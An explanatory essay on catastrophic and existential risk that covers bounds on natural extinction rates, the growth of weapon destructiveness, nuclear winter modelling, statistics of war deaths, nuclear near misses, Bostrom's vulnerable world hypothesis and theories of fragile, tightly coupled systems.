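On Ciliberti's average, about one empire in 300 ended each year. Humanity has a much better record of survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be. They use "natural risk" to mean the risk from anything that earlier humans also faced, such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, including dangers nobody has yet identified.

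They start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant hazard rate μ, the survival formula becomes e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not absurd. The limits become tighter if the record begins earlier:

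| Start of the record | Length (years) | Rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Over a century, the limits in the first row come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. The hazard need not have been constant, because the method works equally well for the average over the whole period. But the method is valid only if natural risks are no higher now than they were for most of that time.

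The bound applies only to extinction. A volcanic eruption that killed half of humanity and ended every state would not break the species' record of survival. Natural causes of global collapse could therefore be much more common than natural causes of extinction.

### Only survivors can look back

The main objection to this argument is that humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck. If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, no one would be here to do the calculation. Anyone who does it must belong to a species that survived long enough to develop science, however dangerous its past was.

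Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this selection effect matters. In their simplest model, early humans have a constant chance per year of becoming observers, meaning a species able to study its own past. Allowing for the effect then raises the stricter limit by a factor of at most about 1.2 and the looser one by less than 2. The change is small because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that become observers mostly do so early, before they die out, and so they find only a short record. If the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, observers would typically find that their species was only about a thousand years old, even if becoming an observer normally took a million years. Humans find a record of at least 200,000 years, which is still evidence against a high extinction rate.

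The objection succeeds if becoming an observer always takes nearly 200,000 years. Every observer would then look back on a long record whatever the risk was, so the record would provide almost no information about it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because chance plays a part in nearly every biological and cultural change. They point out that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

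The history of agriculture gives the objection some support. Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate set the timing. But humans might also have started farming in a warm period about 125,000 years ago, and did not. An earlier start was perhaps unlikely, but the objection works only if it was almost impossible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had only about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. The long record is evidence against such a rate unless early observers were about as improbable as that.

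Evidence from other species and from geology avoids most of this problem, because people could have evolved whether or not a given mammal on another continent died out. Even the highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 per million years for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike Earth about once every six million years. Of the hazards they list, only eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres of material come close to the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, and one estimate puts these at once every 17,000 years. Humans survived a much larger eruption 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa did well before and after it.

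So the natural risk of extinction is low, and if the present risk is high, most of it must come from human activity, which includes making natural dangers worse. For example, a new disease that might once have died out in one valley can now spread by plane. For such diseases to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction a year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 on the loosest limit in the table, and by at least 870 on the tightest.

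Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the present risk of human extinction is probably high. As an illustration, they cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk in that year alone was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the stricter natural limit. But Kennedy's estimate was a personal judgement, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption.

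The 81 years since the first atomic bomb are too few to settle the question. By the same formula, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long at a hazard rate of 2.8% a year, so only higher rates look unlikely. At 0.1% a year, humanity would probably die out within a thousand years but would still have a 92% chance of surviving the first 81.

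## How much has the power to destroy grown?

Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty-one years, which is too short a time to show how dangerous they are. People who think that risk rises with technology therefore usually argue from destructive capacity, which is the harm an actor could do with the means available. The term covers four quantities: the most harm one weapon can do, the most harm one actor can do, the cost of a given amount of harm, and the number of actors able to inflict it. These have not risen together. The most powerful bomb ever exploded dates from 1961, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986, while the number of nuclear-armed states has risen to nine.

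### From swords to hydrogen bombs

The longest series on the lethality of single weapons originated with Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian. He directed the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army of weapons from the fourth century BC to the Korean War. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017), the army wanted the study as unclassified support for 45 secret studies of tactical nuclear weapons.

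Dupuy later worked out a theoretical lethality index. He multiplied the number of strikes a weapon can make in an hour by the number of people each strike can hit and the chance that a hit disables them, then adjusted the result for range, accuracy and reliability. His published values, rounded, include these:

| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 23 |
| Longbow | 36 |
| Flintlock musket, 18th century | 43 |
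| Magazine rifle, 1903 | 500 |
| Machine gun, First World War | 3,500 |
| French 75 mm field gun, 1897 | 390,000 |
| Atomic bomb, 20 kilotons | 49 million |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1 megaton | 700 million |

Dupuy's index for weapons a foot soldier could carry less than doubles between the sword and the flintlock, a span of more than two thousand years. Nearly all the growth comes after 1850. If the index is even roughly right, the power of weapons changed too little in antiquity to explain why some ancient states lasted and others fell.

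The index has serious weaknesses, though. Dupuy assumed that the targets stand packed together in the open, but soldiers spread out as weapons improve. He estimated that an army of 100,000 covered about one square kilometre in antiquity and nearly 3,000 square kilometres in the Second World War. He made a second index to allow for this, and found that the share of an army killed or wounded in a day's fighting had fallen during the same centuries that lethality rose sharply. The scores also depend partly on opinion. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation in Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018), his group devised its own scores because other organisations had documented theirs so badly, but it too used military judgement to decide which variables mattered.

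Explosive yield is simpler to measure. The heaviest bomb the Royal Air Force dropped in 1945 exploded with the force of about 6.5 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tonnes, and a bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961 yielded 50 million tonnes. The record therefore rose almost eight-million-fold in 16 years, and nobody has broken it in the 65 years since.

The area that a blast flattens grows only with about the two-thirds power of the yield, because the energy spreads upwards as well as outwards. The fifty-megaton Soviet bomb had over 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but would have flattened only about 220 times the area. Fifty one-megaton bombs would flatten nearly four times as much as one fifty-megaton bomb. Once missiles became accurate and could carry several warheads, the superpowers had little use for giant bombs. The largest bomb in the American arsenal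 today yields about 1.2 megatons.

No comparable series exists for the cost of a given amount of harm, but the bombings of Tokyo and Hiroshima in 1945 make a good comparison. In March of that year, almost 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people, roughly as many as died at Hiroshima. The US Strategic Bombing Survey calculated that it would have taken 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to do the damage that one aircraft did to Hiroshima. So at first the atomic bomb mainly made it easier for the United States to cause destruction it could already cause. The Manhattan Project had cost about two billion dollars, but most of that went on factories and research, and each later bomb cost far less.

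### Fewer warheads, more owners

Technology has advanced a great deal since the 1980s, but nuclear arsenals have shrunk. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the total at the start of 2026 at about 12,187, a fall of 83%. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, when the American and Russian governments decided they wanted fewer warheads, although their engineers still knew how to build them.

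The most harm that one state could do therefore probably peaked in the 1980s. This counts against the view that destructive capacity follows automatically from technical ability. But warhead counts leave out a good deal, and Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's total with similar totals in the 1950s, because modern forces are vastly more capable.

The decline may also be ending. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that states hold 9,745 warheads for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier. The overall total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and new warheads may soon outnumber the dismantled ones. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that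 the number of usable warheads has risen for nine years in a row. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

One state had nuclear weapons in 1945, five had them by 1964, and nine have them now. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, has perhaps 60 warheads. Yet nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. South Africa has since dismantled its six bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

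Treaties and alliances helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and so did the difficulty of producing the material for them. The principles of a simple bomb have been public for decades, but enriched uranium and plutonium still take large, expensive plants to make, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. Less destructive attacks don't face this obstacle. In 2001 nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in a plot that cost about half a million dollars. They used other people's airliners as weapons, a destructive capacity that no count of arsenals would include. Whether a biological weapon would face an obstacle as great as enriching uranium is a separate question.

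### What the arsenals could do

A nuclear war might kill more people through famine than through its blasts. Burning cities produce soot, and if the soot rises above the weather, rain can't wash it out. It can then spread around the world and dim the sunlight for years, so that crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how much food each country would have after wars of different sizes. They worked with a world population of 6.7 billion. Three of their cases show the range:

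| War | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

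In the largest war, the harvest of the main crops would fall by about 90% within three or four years.

These figures depend heavily on what the survivors do. The team assumed that international trade in food stops, that people eat the stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. In the middle case, the harvest would still feed everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared the food equally around the world. Nobody expects that after a nuclear war, but the famine in this case would be largely a failure of distribution. The team also left out hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight, which could save many lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could kill many people.

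Another assumption is the size of the largest war, which uses 4,400 warheads, a little more than all the nuclear states combined have deployed today. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, takes 2,000 warheads as a plausible baseline for a large war.

Critics mostly dispute how much soot would rise high enough, and much less how that soot would affect the climate. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from 100 small bombs in India and Pakistan. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so it left the air fairly soon, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter. When they placed five million tonnes near that height,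 their model gave about the same cooling as earlier studies.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist who had helped set out the original scenario, and several colleagues objected that the simulated city held too little fuel, that the wind was too strong for a firestorm, that the model left out the heat clouds release as they form, and that the simulation was too short. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team defended its wind speed and ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, but agreed that the heat from clouds needed more work.

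*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effects depended heavily on the amount of fuel. With 10 kilograms of burned material per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the climate did not change. With 160 kilograms and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen years in earlier simulations.

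Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the sceptics tend to work for the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, while those who expect severe cooling tend to work at universities and civilian agencies. That is a reason to check the sceptics' assumptions, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. It is also hard to explain the Livermore result by institutional interest, since it allows for cooling if cities burn as fiercely as some did in the Second World War. The National Academies did no modelling of their own and found that the fires and how people would respond were the most uncertain factors.

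A full war between the United States and Russia could therefore plausibly kill billions of people and bring down global civilisation. Extinction is less plausible, because even in the worst case in the table, well over a billion people would have food, and Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most countries. Damage to the ozone layer would cause far fewer additional deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the century after the smallest war.

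### How much harm wars have done

People can do great harm without great destructive capacity. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and small arms murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Great capacity also need not lead to great harm, as the tens of thousands of nuclear warheads built since 1945 have killed nobody in war.

Some writers go further and think that war itself is in decline. *Apparent decline of war*, a news item from around 2011, reports that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind had fallen over the centuries, and that the long peace, the absence of war between great powers since 1945, was part of this trend. If he is right, wars became less deadly while weapons became far deadlier, which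 is the opposite of what a simple version of the technology claim predicts.

The main objection is statistical and originates with Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who collected data on wars in the first half of the twentieth century. He concluded that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, which means that very large wars are rare but much more common than the size of typical wars would suggest. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 and found that both patterns fit. Half of these wars killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

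In Clauset's fit, which covers wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls with the 0.53 power of that size. Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Few everyday quantities follow a power law like this. Clauset writes that if the heights of Americans did, with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who measured a few thousand of these people could easily find no giants and wrongly conclude that none were left.

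For the same reason, a long peace is weak evidence. Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To see whether this could be chance, he kept the dates of all the wars and drew their sizes at random from the historical record. In 62% of these simulated histories, some period at least as long as 1940 to 2003 had five or fewer large wars. The long peace would have to last until about 2100 to stand out clearly from chance. Under his model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is about 60%.

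Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied so widely that seventy years without one would not be unusual. Old death tolls are unreliable (estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million), but the results held when Cirillo and Taleb varied the tolls between the lowest and highest estimates. Because the largest wars are so rare, most periods don't include one, so the recorded average death toll is probably too low. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb estimates that the true average is about three times the recorded one.

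Pinker measured war deaths as a share of the world's population, while his critics prefer absolute numbers. Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that more people in Canada would make a war in Yemen bloodier. That is a fair point about what causes wars, but the share is the better measure of whether a civilisation can survive one. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. The wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China, fought with crossbows rather than bombs, killed 19%, the largest share of any conflict on their list. The Chinese figure may be much too high, because it relies on tax registers, which miss survivors when tax collection breaks down.

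The political scientist Bear Braumoeller answered Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019) by examining separately how often states start conflicts and how far those conflicts escalate. He found that states started fewer conflicts only after the Cold War ended, and that wars, once begun, were as likely as ever to grow very large. Pinker had already written about the heavy tail and did not promise that the peace would last. Scholars still dispute whether the peace since 1945 has a cause that might persist, such as trade, democracy or fear of nuclear war, or whether it needs no explanation.

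Clauset's test needs another century to confirm a fall in the risk of large wars, so it could easily miss a rise too. His results show that the sizes of wars did not obviously change over 180 years of technical progress. But none of the 95 wars involved two sides attacking each other with nuclear weapons, so the fitted curve may be a poor guide to how large such a war would be.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

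No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the survival formula, a constant rate of about 3.7% a year would have left only a 5% chance of 81 years without such use. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant rate from zero to 3.7% a year. That range includes both one use every 27 years on average (3.7% a year) and about one every thousand years (0.1% a year). The record does rule out a rate of 10% a year, which would have left only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of 81 years without use.

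Near misses show some of the ways a nuclear war might have begun. In October 1962 American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack until officers checked with the radar stations. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm although he could not be sure. In 1995 Russian officers briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attack, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a launch.

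Turning such events into a hazard rate requires knowing how likely each was to end in a nuclear attack, which nobody knows. Suppose there were five serious near misses in the 81 years. The rate would be about 0.6% a year if each had a one in ten chance of ending in an attack, and 0.06% if each had a one in a hundred chance. The safe outcome of all five is weak evidence that the chances were low, because even if each had a 45% chance of ending in an attack, there would be a 5% chance that none did.

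An optimist may say that the safeguards worked in each of these incidents, since officers checked the alarm and held back. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that extra safeguards can complicate a system and so cause failures that nobody foresaw. The list of incidents is certainly incomplete, because governments keep them secret for decades, and some of the stories have probably been exaggerated. Still, the accounts of 1962 and 1983 make it hard to believe that the risk in those years was practically zero.

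The false alarms also support the technology claim more directly than the count of quiet years. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders who fear losing their own missiles on the ground have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. By contrast, when sirens sounded by mistake in London on the first day of the war in 1939, people went to the shelters and came out again.

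## Why might technical progress leave a civilisation more vulnerable?

The false alarms of the Cold War suggest that the danger of a technology depends on who can use it and what they have reason to fear, as well as on how much it can destroy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) built a general theory on this idea. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

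Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he credits luck rather than wise policy. He also doubts that any past civilisation was destroyed by its own inventions, although he mentions Easter Island as a local population that may have been, in part. European ships and weapons did destroy societies in the Americas and Australia, but those societies had not invented them. His theory therefore gives almost no support to the claim that dangerous technology explains ancient collapses.

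### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

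Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. It is still far short of extinction, and if Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 19% is right, the wars of the Three Kingdoms exceeded it with weapons as simple as crossbows. Bostrom set the threshold low because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic measures. But survivors might recover from such devastation, so the hypothesis could be true without explaining why a civilisation disappears for good. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, which would need separate evidence.

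Bostrom describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable. In the first, which he calls Type 1, mass destruction becomes easy. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine", and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and others would have found the secret anyway. No government could have removed all the world's glass and metal. If one person in a million were willing to use such a bomb, that would be more than 8,000 people today.

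The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each use has to be to devastate civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough.

A second kind of vulnerability arises when powerful states have reasons to attack first (Type 2a). By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because each had little hope of finding all the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion can disable missiles over a wide area, and launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first would survive almost unharmed, or might believe it would, so in a crisis both would be afraid to wait.

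Many small harms can also add up to a catastrophe (Type 2b). If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, emissions that would actually warm the planet by about 3°C might instead warm it by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause the disaster, and none would need to intend it. Bostrom guesses that half of humanity might take a collectively ruinous action even if it saved each person less than 1% of annual income.

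The last possibility is a hidden danger that people discover only by triggering it (Type 0). Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A similar mistake in 1945 would have ended life on Earth if a nuclear explosion had been able to ignite the atmosphere.

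### What the urn can show

If a fixed share p of the balls in the urn is black, the chance of drawing no black balls in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. For any p above zero, this chance approaches zero as the draws continue, so anyone who keeps drawing will almost certainly draw a black ball eventually. If one ball in a thousand is black, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in a thousand attempts is about 63%.

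But nobody knows p, and it may be zero. Suppose two people have each seen 1,000 safe draws. The first began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She should now put the chance of drawing a black ball at 1 in 1,002 on the next draw, about half within the next thousand, and 100% in the long run. The second began with a 50% belief that the urn contained no black balls, and spread the other 50% evenly over the same values. He should now put the chance of ever drawing one at about 1 in 1,000. Their estimates differ only because they started with different assumptions about p.

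Neither should rely much on those thousand draws, because inventions build on one another and the later ones are more powerful, so the safety of bronze and bicycles is poor evidence about engineered viruses. A civilisation that had drawn a black ball might also have no survivors to count the draws. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That position is fair, but it falls well short of explaining why civilisations fail. Since no run of safe draws could refute the hypothesis, the case for it has to come from evidence about particular technologies.

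Bostrom defines technology broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as well as machines. An ideology that led to the death of 15% of humanity would therefore confirm his vulnerable world hypothesis even if its followers used only old weapons. The broad definition makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but also makes it less about growing technical power.

The astronomer Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. He points out that a car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic knows which groups depend on which and where they are likely to fail. Researchers could likewise map how possible technologies depend on one another, find the dangerous ones in advance and steer away from them. Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He suggests imagining that the balls have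 textures that hint at their colours, and that elastic bands join some of them, so one invention pulls others out with it.

Such a map would be useful but hard to draw, as Szilard's walk shows. Rutherford knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, and he dismissed nuclear energy just before Szilard saw how to release it. An accurate map would also show a would-be attacker where to look. Bostrom similarly warns that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

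Some inventions make later ones safer. The missile submarine was a terrible weapon, but it reduced the reward for striking first. When chemists found that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. A vulnerability in Bostrom's sense can therefore close once a defence becomes affordable. This is why he recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if people eventually invent everything possible, a vaccine is worth far more if it comes before an engineered disease than after it, and Bostrom's urn metaphor gives no reason to expect either order.

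### Remedies with risks of their own

Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world and finds most of them inadequate. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help little against cheap weapons. Nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent disaster only if the number required lies between half the old total and the old total. That interval spans about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the possible range covers four, halving would work in about 7.5% of cases, in line with Bostrom's own estimate of 5 to 10%.

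He concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance would give general protection. His example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recordings and can send police or a drone. If this cost about $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Governments might have to build it in advance, because a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within days. To stop states from attacking each other, he would add an authority able to impose a solution on all of them.

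Bostrom presents the danger as one reason for such powers, which other reasons might outweigh, and does not say that the world should adopt them. He says little about the drawbacks because they are well known. He admits that a surveillance system held in reserve would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that either remedy could make civilisation more vulnerable overall. Strong state control has a bad record, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda.

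Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that an authoritarian state could take over such a system, and that scholars should not assume on everyone's behalf that this risk is acceptable. Ćirković adds that repression may create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, although persecution has certainly radicalised real people. But if, as Bostrom calculates, halving the number of willing attackers removes only 5 to 10% of the risk from cheap weapons, doubling it adds only a similar amount.

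Ćirković also defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, two scholars of international politics who, he says, misunderstood the proposal. He reads Bostrom as accepting more surveillance only in proportion to the threat, so a moderate danger would not justify the Panopticon. This answers the charge that Bostrom favours surveillance whatever the danger, but governments could still misjudge the threat. They would have to estimate its size before anyone had seen the weapon, and those that wanted more power would have a motive to exaggerate it.

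The most serious objection to universal surveillance is that it could create a worldwide tyranny nobody can overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 1% but created a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. The total chance of disaster would fall from 10% to 3%. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation is low enough to include the death of 15% of humanity, from which people may recover, while they could not, by definition, recover from the tyranny. Whether surveillance is worth its risks therefore depends on how much of the devastation it prevents would have been permanent, and Bostrom's threshold leaves that open.

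### Accidents and fragile systems

Other writers think a civilisation could fail without a black ball, because its ordinary technologies depend on one another too closely. This view draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, which began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

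Each fault was small, and Perrow argued that no one could have foreseen the combination. He expected such accidents in any system whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily see or predict, and which is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complicated, but the rest of it carries on if a lecture is cancelled, whereas a reactor's operators have only minutes to act. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, however rare they are. Scott Sagan built on this idea when he warned about extra safeguards for nuclear weapons.

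The safety of air travel is evidence against a strong version of Perrow's theory. Airliners and air traffic control are complex and leave little time to correct errors, but the risk of death per flight is now dozens of times lower than in the 1970s. Much of this improvement came from studying crashes and changing designs, training and procedures in response. A global civilisation cannot learn from its own complete failure in this way, because there would be no other civilisation to apply the lessons.

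Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, extends this kind of worry to civilisation as a whole. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its N components. If component i fails with probability F_i in a year, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

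1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N).

If a system fails whenever any one of its components fails, and each component has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a system with 100 components has a 9.5% chance of failing. With 1,000 components the chance is 63%.

Manheim illustrates the trend with farming. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and it could often borrow what it lacked from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, all the farms that use them lose the service at the same time. He thinks this risk is probably not yet critical.

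The formula does not show that complex systems become more fragile, because the result depends on whether the parts have backups. If each of the 1,000 components had an independent backup with the same 0.1% chance of failing, the system's chance of failing would drop from 63% to about 0.1%. Backups give this much protection only if they do not fail for the same reason as the originals. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The incident supports Manheim's point about shared failures, but most services were working again within days, which counts against the idea that such failures easily lead to collapse.

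Manheim acknowledges that his hypothesis rests on three assumptions. In at least one vital system, such as food or transport, new technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience. Economic growth must not create so much surplus that societies can easily afford resilience. Some weaknesses must also stay hard to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample to the first assumption, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Manheim replies that designers prepare for the faults they expect and save money by preparing for little else. This is plausible but doesn't show that unexpected faults will grow faster than the ability to repair them. Long supply lines have also saved many lives. A medieval district with a failed harvest could starve while another had grain to spare, whereas trade now usually brings food in. Connection makes local disasters less common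 but may make a worldwide one more likely, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers commonly analyse sudden shocks together with hidden weaknesses. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) applies this method to existential risk, which it expresses as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the outside source of harm, vulnerability is a weakness that makes people likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. Some vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food. Others come from neglect, mistaken action or deliberate choice, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

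Models of famine after a nuclear war show how much vulnerability matters. In the middle case, the same harvest could feed everyone or leave billions of people hungry, depending on how people used and shared it. The death toll would therefore depend heavily on factors other than the number of warheads.

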